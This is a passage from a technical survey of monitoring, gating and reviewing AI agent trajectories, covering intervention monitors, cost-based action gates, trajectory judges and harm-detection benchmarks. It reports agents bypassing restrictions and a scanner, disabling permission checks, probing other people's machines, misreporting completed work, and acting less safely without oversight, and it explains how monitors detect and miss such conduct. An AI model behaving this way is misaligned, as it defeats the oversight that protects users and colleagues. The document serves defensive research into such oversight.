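The first term is large when the agent would probably fail alone and succeed with help. The second is large when help would probably turn a success into a failure, and λ sets its weight. The controller refreshes only if u is high enough and there are signs of an error. This raised success from 70.33% to 73.33%, or nine more successes in 300 runs, and the controller never refreshed a run that had correct information.

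Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They took 1,864 runs by two agents on three benchmarks, intervened separately at nearly every step in four different ways, and let the agent finish each time. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings. The signals that best predicted failure were not the best at identifying when to intervene. The first mistake also tended to come late in a run, while interventions were most useful in the middle.

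Li and colleagues used these endings to train a monitor that estimates how much an intervention would improve the result at each step. They also gave it a harm budget, which limits the share of successful runs it may disturb. For a 10% budget, they set its threshold so that it would have intervened in only 10% of successful training runs. If this holds on new tasks, d cannot exceed 0.10, because the monitor cannot disrupt a run it leaves alone. An agent that fails on 30% of tasks would then benefit from any recovery rate above about 0.23, since 0.30 × 0.23 ≈ 0.70 × 0.10.

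The monitor raised the average score in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and timing. The gains ranged from 1.0 to 25.9 points and averaged 7.8. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone apps, intervening once in every run lowered one agent's success by 9.9 points, whereas the monitor raised it by about one point.

Part of the improvement came from giving the agent a second attempt. For one agent on ALFWorld, a monitor that could rewind finished runs raised the score by 10.7 points, but this was only 5.0 points more than the gain from rewinding to the same step without advice. Rewinding also requires reversible actions. The method takes a lot of work, because developers must collect new alternative endings for each agent and type of task.

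### Critics that inspect the live state

A critic can also reduce disruption by checking whether something is wrong before it objects. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a critic that waits until a coding agent considers its work finished. The critic then runs its own tests in the agent's working environment and reports any faults to the agent, but cannot change the work.

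Across seven agent models, this raised average success by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. The agents already succeeded on 55% and 71% of these tasks, so intervention could help even when agents usually succeeded. The critic added at most 25% to the cost. In one task, an agent had translated a program from COBOL to Python, and the translation passed the agent's own tests. The critic found that one subtraction produced a minus sign that the original format does not allow, and the agent could reproduce the fault and fix it.

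The critic did not help every model in every version, and the study used only about 30 tasks from each benchmark. Checking can also turn a correct result into a failure, as happened in a version without a separate critic. The system asked an agent to recheck its finished work, and the agent pushed test files to live Git branches and left them there.

Inspecting the apps helped less during a run than after it. Li and colleagues tested four interventions, including a critic that examined a copy of the apps before commenting. On AppWorld, with Gemma-4-31B as the agent, a monitor that used this critic raised the score by 2.2 points when it rewound finished runs, but by only 0.2 points when it intervened during them. Advice based on common mistakes from other tasks added about 4.5 points either way. The two studies used different tasks and agents, so they do not prove that late review is better,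 but a critic of finished work has more to test and cannot interrupt the agent's reasoning.

A gate can also inspect the live state before a single call. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a system that lists the assumptions behind a proposed action and checks each one without changing anything. For example, if a script imports a function, the system checks whether that function exists. Before the branch deletion, a similar check could look up when each of the twelve branches last changed on the server and find that a colleague added work yesterday.

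### Why irreversible harm needs another rule

The condition p > d/(r + d) counts every failed task equally, so it is unsuitable for deciding whether to stop a dangerous action. If the agent deletes the remote branches and the benchmark checks only that the old branches are gone, the run counts as a success. Stopping the deletion would count as a disruption, even though it saved a colleague's work.

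For dangerous actions, it makes more sense to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let q be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, L the cost of the harm, and c the cost of blocking an action that was fine. Allowing the action costs qL on average, and blocking it costs (1 − q)c. Blocking is therefore cheaper when qL > (1 − q)c, which is the same as

q > c/(c + L)

*PRISM* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to decide when an assistant should offer help that nobody requested.

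Suppose that wrongly blocking an action wastes five minutes of the user's time, and that deleting the remote branches would destroy 40 hours (2,400 minutes) of work. The gate should block the deletion if the probability of harm exceeds 5/2,405, or about 0.2%. If the agent tries to delete only local branches, which would take ten minutes to restore from the server, the threshold is 5/15, or about 33%. At an estimated 5% probability of harm, the gate should therefore block the remote deletion but allow the local one.

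The formula counts no loss from a correct block. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) considers an agent that hands doubtful decisions to a person, who spends time on them whether or not the agent was right. The threshold for the probability of error is then c/L. For the remote deletion, this is also about 0.2%, because the two formulas give nearly the same result when L is much larger than c.

Such low thresholds require accurate estimates of small probabilities. A gate that cannot distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk cannot apply a threshold of 0.2%. *Act or Escalate?* proves that a consistent bias in the estimates raises the expected loss. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds a separate limit on the probability of serious harm, so a low average loss is not enough to permit an action. A fixed rule needs no estimate, which is another reason to use one for the few actions that could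 be disastrous.

A gate may also have options between allowing an action and blocking it. *CASEL* (2026) multiplies the probability that an action is wrong by the damage it would do, then chooses among running the action, checking it further, trying it in an isolated environment, asking the user to clarify, requesting approval and declining. Each option takes a different amount of computation and of the user's time.

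### What makes a wrong block cheap or expensive

The time c lost to a wrong block depends largely on what happens afterward. If the block ends the run and wastes an hour of work, the threshold for the remote deletion rises to 60/2,460, or 2.4%. If the agent finds another way within a minute, the threshold falls to about 0.04%. A gate can therefore be much stricter for the same total time lost if the agent can recover easily.

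A useful rejection includes the reason and the available alternatives. In an example from *Soteria* (2026), an agent cancelling a flight tries to skip a required check on whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The system blocks the call and returns an error that lists the permitted actions. The agent performs the check and continues. Anthropic reports that after a block in auto mode, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. In MiniMax-M2.1's repeated rollbacks, by contrast, the agent retries without learning what was wrong until it runs out of steps.

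Waiting for a person's answer raises c. If that person has gone home, a wrong block may waste eight hours instead of five minutes. The threshold for the remote deletion would then be 480/2,880, or about 17%, which is far too lenient when a colleague's work is at risk. An agent that can continue with other work while it waits loses much less time, so the gate can stay strict.

A blocking check also delays the actions it allows. Suppose each check takes one second, a wrong block wastes a minute, and one call in 1,000 is harmful. At the error rates Anthropic first published for auto mode, checking 1,000 calls adds 1,000 seconds of waiting, wastes about 240 seconds on wrong blocks, and prevents 0.83 harmful actions on average. The check is worthwhile if a harmful action would waste more than about 25 minutes. If fixed rules let 900 harmless calls skip the check, that threshold falls to about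 two and a half minutes.

*Cadence* (2026) describes a monitor that avoids the delay by inspecting the run every few steps while the agent keeps working. By the time the monitor's advice arrives, the agent may already have fixed the mistake or deleted the branches.

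## Scoring a finished trajectory

Reviewing a finished run avoids these disruptions and delays. Methods range from a few lines of code to a second agent that investigates the result.

Suppose the branch-cleaning agent makes all three of its mistakes in one run. It lists the branches five times, deletes twelve old ones locally with one command, deletes the same twelve from the shared server with another, and tells the user it deleted nine. The run contains seven tool calls.

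### What the trajectory must contain

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that checks whether agents followed their instructions. It converts logs from different systems into one format that contains the agent's standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools, and every message between the user, the agent and the tools, in order.

Many logs contain only the tool calls and what they returned. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, point out that such a log shows whether the agent used the right tools, but not whether it told the user the truth or followed the rules. They separate an agent's actions into reading, writing (changing something) and communicating, and store them with the policy and the state of the system at each step. A reviewer can then make four comparisons:

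- Tool results and statements: did the agent report the data correctly?
- Policy and statements: did it describe the rules correctly?
- Policy and actions: did the rules allow what it did?
- Statements and actions: did it do what it told the user it did?

In the branch run, comparing statements with actions reveals the false count. Comparing policy with actions could reveal the deletion from the server, but only if the record includes a rule about shared branches. Measuring efficiency also requires recording each step's duration and token count.

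### Good results from bad routes

Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 runs from τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark that scores the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score in 58 runs, and AgentPex found at least one broken rule in 48 of them (83%). In one run, a customer asked the agent to cancel duplicate flight bookings. The agent cancelled the right two but never looked them up again to confirm that the cancellations had worked.

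Many of the violations were trivial. Of the 723 that AgentPex found in Claude's runs, 449 were cases where Claude wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade but a customer would hardly notice.

Cao and colleagues used a narrower set of requirements on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The agent had to follow the policy, state the policy and the data accurately, act consistently with what it said, respect the user's wishes and answer the user's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs failed at least one of these requirements, depending on the model and the type of task. GPT-5, for example, repeatedly promised an action after the user had confirmed it and then never made the tool call. The researchers reviewed all 131 such runs in the airline tasks by hand and agreed with the LLM judge on about 94% of them, so most of the violations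 were real, though not equally serious.

### Code checks and reference trajectories

Checks written in ordinary code take the least compute. A script can check which Git branches still exist, confirm that each tool call had valid inputs, and count identical calls. In the branch run, it would find the four repeated listings.

Code can also compare a run with a reference trajectory, a correct route that somebody wrote down in advance. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers four ways to do this in its agentevals package:

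- A strict match requires the same calls in the same order.
- An unordered match requires the same calls in any order.
- A superset match requires every call in the reference and allows extra ones.
- A subset match allows no calls from outside the reference.

By default, two calls match only if they use the same tool with the same arguments.

Suppose the reference trajectory for cleaning up local branches is to list their dates, check which are already merged into the main branch, and delete those that are both old and merged. The table shows how four other runs would score.

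| The agent's run | Acceptable? | Strict | Unordered | Superset | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up merges, list dates, delete | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Delete, list dates, look up merges | No | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| List dates, look up merges, delete, confirm | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| List dates, look up merges, delete, delete from the server too | No | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

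Strict matching rejects the first run even though the two lookups are independent. Unordered matching accepts it, but also accepts a run that deletes before doing the lookups. Superset matching allows both a sensible confirmation and an unauthorised deletion. None of the four modes separates the acceptable runs from the unacceptable ones.

A developer could write more references, but there may be many valid ways to do a task. For example, Trail of Bits' *git-cleanup*, a set of instructions for Claude Code, has the agent sort branches into merged, squash-merged (merged as a single combined change), superseded and active. An agent that followed these instructions would work carefully but fail to match a reference based on dates. Reference matching makes most sense for fixed procedures, such as looking up a policy before authorising a refund.

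In *TRAJECT-Bench*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) made reference matching workable by removing tools that did the same job as another, so that each request would have one clear reference. The benchmark, presented at ICLR 2026, has 1,228 tools and 5,670 requests. Independent calls can come in any order, while calls that need an earlier result form a chain. The benchmark measures exact match (whether the agent chose exactly the reference tools), inclusion (the share of reference tools it chose) and usage (whether it gave the tools the right arguments).

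These measures can show where a model goes wrong. On indirectly worded requests, Claude 3.7 chose 55.4% of the reference tools on average but matched the full set only 13.5% of the time, so it usually had part of the solution. Exact match fell most steeply as the number of tools needed rose from three to five.

Even here, a model can succeed without matching the reference. GPT-5 mini matched the reference on 15.5% of the indirect requests but answered 38.0% correctly, so it answered at least 22.5% correctly without the reference tools. It may have found another route or already known the answer. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) adds that on TRAJECT-Bench a model mainly has to predict its calls in one go, with all the tool descriptions in the prompt. This setup can't measure how an agent recovers from an error, so the study adapted the benchmark to make a live agent search for its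 tools and let it retry failed calls.

### One judge call for a long trajectory

An LLM judge needs a rubric but no reference. AgentPex derives the rubric from the agent's instructions. For the airline agent, it extracted 68 rules about responses and 36 about the order of steps. Reviewing one run takes about nine model calls and 139 seconds, and costs about $0.019. That price is probably acceptable for a hundred runs, but a company with thousands of runs a day may want something cheaper and faster.

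Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, published a system in October that uses one judge call per run. LiteTrajEval first shortens the trajectory to at most 50,000 characters. The longest in their tests had about 361,000. It works as follows:

1. Before any reviews, a language model reads tool outputs from past runs and writes rules for recognising warnings and errors. This happens once for each type of task.
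2. For a new run, ordinary code keeps the task, the final answer and the list of steps, and uses the rules to label each step "ok", "warning" or "error".
3. The code rewrites bulky outputs in a more compact format and replaces repeated text with a short reference to where it first appeared.
4. If the record is still too long, the code shortens outputs labelled "ok" first, starting with the longest, then warnings and finally errors.
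5. A judge reads the result and returns rubric scores, the steps where the run went wrong, and a probable cause.

In step 4, let ℓᵢ be the length of output i and Mₛ the minimum for its status s, which is lowest for "ok" and highest for "error". The output keeps cᵢ characters, where

min(ℓᵢ, Mₛ) ≤ cᵢ ≤ ℓᵢ and Σcᵢ ≤ B

and B is the space available for outputs. Suppose B is 10,000 characters, two "ok" outputs have 12,000 and 3,000, and an error message has 4,000. The code cuts the longest output to 3,000 and leaves the others whole. Within that output, it keeps the passages most relevant to the task and to the step's input, and avoids passages that resemble those it has already kept.

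Phan and colleagues compared LiteTrajEval with AgentRx on 73 failed runs, using GPT-5 mini as the judge for both. AgentRx is an earlier system that makes several calls per run.

| | AgentRx | LiteTrajEval |
|---|---|---|
| Research and web tasks: human-marked failures located within three steps | 45.4% | 83.1% |
| Retail tasks: human-marked failures located within three steps | 59.2% | 82.1% |
| Cost for all 73 runs | $2.46 | $0.42 |
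| Total time | 15,990 seconds | 1,840 seconds |

The savings are clear, but the accuracy figures are less so. They cover only runs in which the evaluator reported a fault, though both systems reported one in at least 86% of the runs in each set. Extra guesses also do not lower the score, and in the example that Phan and colleagues print, LiteTrajEval named three steps while AgentRx named one. Because every run had failed, the test does not measure how often LiteTrajEval would find fault with a good run.

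That example also shows why the rules cannot replace the judge. A customer wanted to cancel a garden hose, and the agent cancelled the whole order. The cancellation worked, so no error message appeared. The rules alone flagged 31.0% of the failed retail runs, compared with 89.6% when GPT-5 mini judged them. The judge missed some failures that began with the user, such as wrong information or a missing confirmation.

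Shortening can remove evidence too. In the branch run, LiteTrajEval would replace the repeated listings with references but keep the steps, so the judge could still count five. But in a much longer run, the code might cut the line showing that a colleague changed a branch yesterday. The listing succeeded, so its status is "ok" and the code protects it least.

### Seven judges instead of one

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang et al., 2025) divides the scoring among specialised judges. GPA stands for goal, plan and action, and each metric covers one of these or the relation between them. The judges score from 0 to 3. The last column of the table gives the results of applying the metrics by hand to the branch run.

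| Metric | What the judge checks | Score for the branch run |
|---|---|---|
| Goal fulfilment | Does the result satisfy the user's goal? | 2: the old branches are gone, but so are the server's copies |
| Plan quality | Is the plan a good way to reach the goal? | 1: it never defines "old" and adds the server |
| Tool selection | Did the agent choose the best tool for each subtask? | 3 |
| Plan adherence | Did it carry out the plan? | 3 |
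| Tool calling | Were the inputs valid, and did the agent interpret the outputs correctly? | 3 |
| Logical consistency | Does each step follow from what came before? | 1: the report contradicts the deletions |
| Execution efficiency | Did it avoid redundant steps and wasted resources? | 1: four of the seven calls are repeats |

Plan quality and plan adherence have to be scored separately because an agent can faithfully carry out a bad plan, as this one did. For a coding agent that showed no plan, Jia and colleagues used only the judges for tool calling, logical consistency and execution efficiency.

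They tested the judges on 59 runs by a research agent in which human experts had marked 281 errors. Together, the specialised judges found 267 of these (95.0%) and identified the exact step for 241 (85.8%). A single general judge found 154 (54.8%) and identified the step for 138 (49.1%), even though it was given a description of how the agent worked. The difference was largest for minor errors, of which the specialised judges found 80.7% and the general judge less than 30%.

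Dividing the work probably helped, but the specialised judges had two other advantages. Their prompts contained worked examples from similar runs, and an error counted as found if any one judge caught it. The 95% also depends on lenient grading. The tool-calling judge scored 96.9% when people decided whether it had found an error, but the same prompt scored 78.6% with an automated grader.

LiteTrajEval's good results with one call are consistent with this, because its judge had to find only the main failures in failed runs. These averaged fewer than two per run, while the research runs contained almost five marked errors each. One call may be enough to find out why a run failed, but a developer who wants a list of everything that went wrong has more reason to use several.

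### A judge that inspects the environment

All these judges rely on the recorded trajectory, which may show no sign of a problem if a tool returned "success" but changed nothing. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tests judges that can check the results themselves. Its 155 tasks and 516 trajectories cover web research, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, a program repeats the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment to reproduce the final state. The judge then inspects that state with tools, for instance by opening a file or querying a table. For web research, the judge searches the live web.

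Shi and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Giving the judge tools raised F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentation slides, where a text record shows little of the result, but less than two on one set of database tasks. Letting the judge take more turns helped, but more reasoning did not always help. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 with medium reasoning effort and 73.8 with high effort.

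The paper concludes that judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them, but Gemini 3 Pro without tools scored 75.1, more than GPT-5 mini with them. The scores are also modest. If half the runs in a set succeeded, a judge that passed every run would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of 67.

In the branch example, a judge with access to the server could confirm that twelve branches are gone, but it would need a copy of the server from before the run to see what they contained and find the colleague's work. This kind of review therefore takes a lot of work to set up. The judge should also have read-only access.

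### Measuring efficiency

The obvious measures of efficiency are the time taken and the number of steps, tokens and repeated calls, but these often disagree. The table uses Cao and colleagues' results for retail tasks. Judged efficiency is the share of runs in which an LLM judge found no redundant or irrelevant calls. A clean success is a successful run that also met all six of their requirements. The two rows marked "calculated" show the average number of tokens per attempt divided by the success rate.

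| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 124 seconds | 29 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Tool calls per task | 7.8 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Tokens per task | 71,200 | 69,600 | 89,200 |
| Judged efficiency | 98% | 89% | 86% |
| Success rate | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Tokens per success (calculated) | 90,000 | 114,000 | 131,000 |
| Clean success rate | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Tokens per clean success (calculated) | 123,000 | 258,000 | 558,000 |

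GPT-5 was the slowest model by far but wasted the fewest calls. Kimi used the fewest tokens per attempt but failed more often, so it used more tokens per success than GPT-5. If an attempt uses c tokens on average and a share s of attempts succeed, each success takes c/s tokens on average. This figure is usually what matters to whoever pays for the agent, although a full comparison would use dollars because token prices differ between models.

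None of these counts shows how much work a task needed. Seven calls may be excessive for one request but efficient for another. Ideally, a reviewer would compare the run with the shortest valid route, but finding that route means searching through every combination of tools that might work. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, consider this intractable when there are many tools, so their framework, TRACE, instead measures how much of what the agent collected was necessary for its answer.

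TRACE stores each tool call, its input and its result as one piece of evidence in an "evidence bank". When the agent has given a correct answer, an LLM judge picks the smallest set of evidence that supports it. If the bank contains n pieces and the answer needs m of them, then

efficiency = m/n

The branch run needed only one listing and two deletions to achieve what it did, so its efficiency would be 3/7, or 0.43. However, TRACE would not score the run because its final report is wrong.

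To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues inserted useless steps into efficient trajectories. GPT-4.1 classified 94.2% of steps correctly with the evidence bank and 81.5% when given the plain transcript. On a second dataset, the bank made little difference to large models but raised a small model's score from 44.6% to 64.1%. Deliberately inserted steps may be easier to recognise than useless steps that agents take on their own.

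Agents with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-7B answered 37% and 39% of questions correctly, but their efficiency scores were 0.78 and 0.90. Each score covers only the questions that the model answered correctly, so part of the gap could come from differences between the two sets of questions.

TRACE can miss waste when every step contributes something. If an agent deleted the twelve branches with twelve separate commands, the run could score 1 because each command was necessary, even though one command would have been enough. TRACE can also penalise caution, because the judge could count a final listing to confirm the deletions as waste if it adds nothing that the answer requires. AgentPex, by contrast, faulted the airline agent for leaving out this kind of check.

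Some extra calls are easier to identify as unnecessary. He et al. found models that fetched the codes of every airport in the world to answer a question about Zurich, or called railway tools when the user had asked only about flights. People and models disagree about which extra calls are wasteful and which are sensible double-checking. Jia et al.'s efficiency judge gave nearly the same scores each time it reviewed a run, but it agreed with a human on a three-level scale in only 35.6% of runs. Jia et al. suspect that it marked runs down for faults unrelated to efficiency.

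### Why one average would mislead

The seven scores for the branch run add up to 14, an average of 2 out of 3. A clumsier agent might ask the user what "old" means, delete only the local branches and report them correctly, but pick an awkward tool, depart from its plan, get several inputs wrong and have to retry. It might score 3 for goal fulfilment, plan quality and logical consistency, 2 for plan adherence, and 1 for tool selection, tool calling and execution efficiency, which also adds up to 14. The average doesn't distinguish this run, which wasted a few minutes, from the first, which may have destroyed a colleague's work and misinformed the user.

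AgentPex limits this problem by capping the average. Some scores count as critical, and the total cannot exceed the lowest of them:

total = min(lowest critical score, weighted average)

If goal fulfilment and logical consistency are critical and all seven scores have equal weight, the first run's overall score drops to 1 and the clumsy run's stays at 2. Efficiency should not be critical for most tasks, because a wasteful run can still be useful.

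Cao and colleagues go further by scoring a run 1 or 0 for success and for each of their six requirements, then multiplying the scores, so a single violation makes the result zero. On the retail tasks, this reversed the order of two models. Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% to 61%), but less often without a violation (16% to 27%). Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this method counts a minor misstatement as much as a serious breach.

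Both methods depend on keeping the scores separate until the end, which is difficult. The false count in the branch report lowers the logical consistency score, but a judge could also mark it down under tool calling, because the agent misread its own command's output. Sharma and colleagues warn that overlapping rules can penalise one mistake several times and make a run look worse than it was. The unauthorised deletion, however, is penalised too little. The run loses a point or two for goal fulfilment and plan quality, but none of the seven metrics covers whether the agent had permission, so a reviewer needs a separate safety label.

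## Finding harm in a trajectory

A reviewer has to consider the calls together to produce that safety label, rather than check each one separately and count the bad ones, because steps that are acceptable individually can combine to cause harm. Suppose the user lets the agent delete twelve old branches from the shared server as long as it keeps a backup. The agent saves copies in a temporary folder at step 4 and deletes the branches at step 5. At step 30 the disk is nearly full, so the agent empties the temporary folder. Each step looks reasonable, but together they destroy the last copies, and a reviewer has to connect step 30 with steps 4 and 5 to see this.

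*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why harm in a trajectory is hard to find. The evidence is sparse, because most steps have nothing to do with the harm. It is delayed, because the consequence can come long after its cause. It is also compositional, meaning that the danger lies in the combination of steps.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When the model met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

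In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's messaging system. It instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit results on GitHub, spent an hour getting around a restriction on outside access, and published its result. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model found a way past it.

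OpenAI concludes that a check must consider the outcome a sequence of actions is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed. A persistent agent can also learn from each block what a gate detects. In the scanner case, the model stated in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was trying to get past the scanner. A reviewer with the full trajectory would have seen these statements, but Claude Code's gate removes the agent's explanations, so it would not have had this evidence.

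OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring access, it turned the observed failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and made it easier for users to inspect what a session had done. OpenAI found that improving the model's results on the new evaluations also made it safer in use.

It also built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it grows, looking for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

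To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity:

- The model started a second coding agent with its permission checks switched off, although the task did not require this.
- When a resource went missing, the model explored other machines that belonged to its user, and tried without success to enter some that belonged to other employees.
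- When its commands kept hanging, the model issued one that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out and did nothing.

The last example is minor only in its outcome, since the model did try to kill everything.

OpenAI gives no catch rate or false alarm rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The replays were also inexact, because the model's behavior is partly random and OpenAI could not rebuild every environment perfectly. In some replays, the model may not have attempted the bad action again. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been tuning them to interrupt less.

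### How ATBench tests reviewers

A benchmark can supply the missing error rates if its trajectories have reliable labels. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, April 2026) contains 1,000 trajectories, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, which average about nine turns and 4,000 tokens. The reviewer receives a finished trajectory and decides whether the agent did anything unsafe. An agent that meets a malicious instruction and ignores it counts as safe.

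The trajectories are synthetic. For each one, the system picks a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail and a type of harm, along with candidate tools from a pool of 2,084. A language model plans the scenario, and further model calls write the user's request, the tool calls, their results and the agent's replies. The system also makes safe and unsafe versions from the same outline, so a reviewer cannot judge safety by topic alone.

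Some scenarios, including the backup example, have a delayed trigger. In the first part, the agent obtains a permission or information that seems harmless. The danger comes in the second part and depends on what the agent obtained. The unsafe agent acts on that permission or information, while the safe agent refuses or checks first.

After automatic filtering, five members of the research team reviewed the whole set, with two people on each trajectory and a third to settle disagreements. They changed only five safe or unsafe verdicts but corrected the more detailed labels on 129 unsafe trajectories.

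The table shows some of the results. The false positive rates come from the published precision and recall. AgentDoG is a small model trained to review agent trajectories.

| Reviewer | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged (calculated) | Precision | Source of risk identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 40% | 68.5% | 33.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 23% | 76.1% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0% | 18% | 79.3% | 18.4% |
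| Qwen3.5-397B | 70.2% | 37% | 65.5% | 7.7% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 88.9% | 61% | 59.2% | 46.8% |

GPT-5.4 has the highest F1 score, 76.7, but a reviewer that flagged every trajectory would score 66. Filters built mainly to screen conversations did much worse. Llama Guard 4 caught 31% of the unsafe trajectories, and Qwen3-Guard caught 0.4%.

Reviewers recognised harm far more often than they could explain it. GPT-5.4 identified how the agent had failed in only 13.5% of unsafe runs. Overlapping categories account for part of the difficulty, but three people who labelled 50 of these runs matched the final label 67.3% of the time. If a flag is escalated with the wrong explanation, the person who receives it may look in the wrong place and dismiss it.

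The best reviewers could usually judge trajectories with delayed triggers correctly. On the subset that tests these, GPT-5.4 was right 96% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78%, while the smaller QwQ-32B was right 10% of the time. But a trajectory of 4,000 tokens is short, so ATBench provides little evidence about runs like those of OpenAI's model, which can last for hours or days.

The synthetic data seem to capture patterns that also occur in other agent records. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 extra trajectories from the same system, its accuracy on R-Judge, an older benchmark of agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%.

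However, the precision figures hold only for a set in which half the runs are unsafe. Precision falls as harm becomes rarer, so GPT-5.4's would drop from 68.5% to about 0.2% if one run in 1,000 were unsafe. Serious incidents can be much rarer than that. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet during tests and found four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A reviewer that wrongly flagged one transcript in a million would have added 481 false alarms.

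### Noticing a risk and acting safely

A trajectory often includes the agent's reasoning, and a reviewer might mistake a sensible warning there for good behaviour. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) scores warnings and behaviour separately. It is a benchmark for testing agents, but the distinction matters equally when reviewing them.

They started with 157 R-Judge records in which the danger arose from ordinary use rather than an attack. They cut each record off just before a critical decision and had the tested model write the next thought and action. They also altered one condition at a time, such as how many people the action would affect or whether anyone could reverse it. In one example, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original record and an intensive care monitor in the altered one.

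The result was 1,249 test items. LLM judges graded the thought on a four-level scale, from treating the request as routine to spelling out what could go wrong. They graded the action separately as safe or unsafe.

Models that described the risk generally acted more safely, but not always. Even when Llama-3.1-8B explained the likely consequences, about half of its actions were unsafe. In September, Anthropic replayed a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, after editing the record to make it clearer that the targets were not simulated. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. A reviewer should therefore base the safety label on the actions and use the reasoning mainly to explain them.

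The benchmark also distinguishes requests that the agent can fulfil safely from those where it has to stop, ask or suggest something else. The leading models acted unsafely on 5–7% of the requests they could fulfil safely and on 27–40% of the others. For most of the other open models, the rates were 12–22% and 58–83%. A set of trajectories in which every request can be fulfilled safely would therefore make agents look much safer than they are.

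Removing human oversight from a scenario, so that nobody could check the action before it took effect, made 45 of 86 previously safe responses unsafe. Increasing the number of people or things affected did the same to 14 of 78. If agents respond to real oversight in the same way, a developer who replaces an action gate with later review may also make the agent behave worse. In some of these cases, though, it is debatable whether the agent had permission. In one, the user had approved sharing customer data before becoming unavailable, so the agent had some reason to think it could proceed.

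The grades are uncertain. The LLM judges agreed with people about the action's safety in 66 of 84 cases (78.6%), even though Shang and colleagues had given the judges a description of the intended risk, which a reviewer of a real run would not have.

### Keeping the evidence in a long record

A judge with a 30-step record can probably connect the backup with its later deletion. A 3,000-step record may not fit into the judge's input, or the judge may miss the relevant lines among so much harmless text. LiteTrajEval shortens the record, but it cuts the outputs of successful steps first, which could remove the details of the backup.

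Keeping notes during the run has a different weakness. MAGE, an earlier system, updates a fixed-size safety memory as the agent works. At step 4, nothing suggests that the temporary folder will matter, so later notes may have replaced the one about the backup by the time the agent empties the folder.

Hong and colleagues instead wait until the whole trajectory is available. They call their method, published in June, Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression. Its short name is also TRACE, but it has nothing to do with the framework by Kim and colleagues that measures efficiency. It has two parts, both built from the same small language model:

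1. The Compressor receives the full trajectory τ followed by 16 special tokens, q₁ to q₁₆, whose values it has learned in training. Each of these tokens can draw on any part of the trajectory. The model's internal values at those 16 positions form a compact summary, S = C(τ, q₁, …, q₁₆).
2. The Reader receives the original trajectory together with S and returns a probability that the run was unsafe, p = R(τ, S).

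Training adjusts the 16 tokens, a small set of added weights in the Compressor, and the Reader's final classifier. It uses only one label per trajectory, "safe" or "unsafe", so no one has to mark which steps were dangerous. The Compressor learns to keep whatever helps the Reader classify the trajectory correctly. The Reader still has the original text, so it can use details missing from S.

Hong and colleagues compared the compression method with ordinary fine-tuning of the same four models. The method's accuracy was 4.9 to 13.2 points higher on ASSEBench, a set of agent interactions, but only 0.8 to 2.9 points higher on R-Judge, whose records are shorter. This difference is consistent with the summary mainly helping to connect distant steps. In a separate test, as conversations grew longer, MAGE's safety score fell from 78% to 55%, while the compression method's fell only from 79% to 76%.

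The third benchmark in the main comparison was Pre-Exec Bench, which Huang and colleagues built to test Safiron. It contains plans, so its results don't measure how well a model finds harm in completed runs. All the models tested had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may need the summary less.

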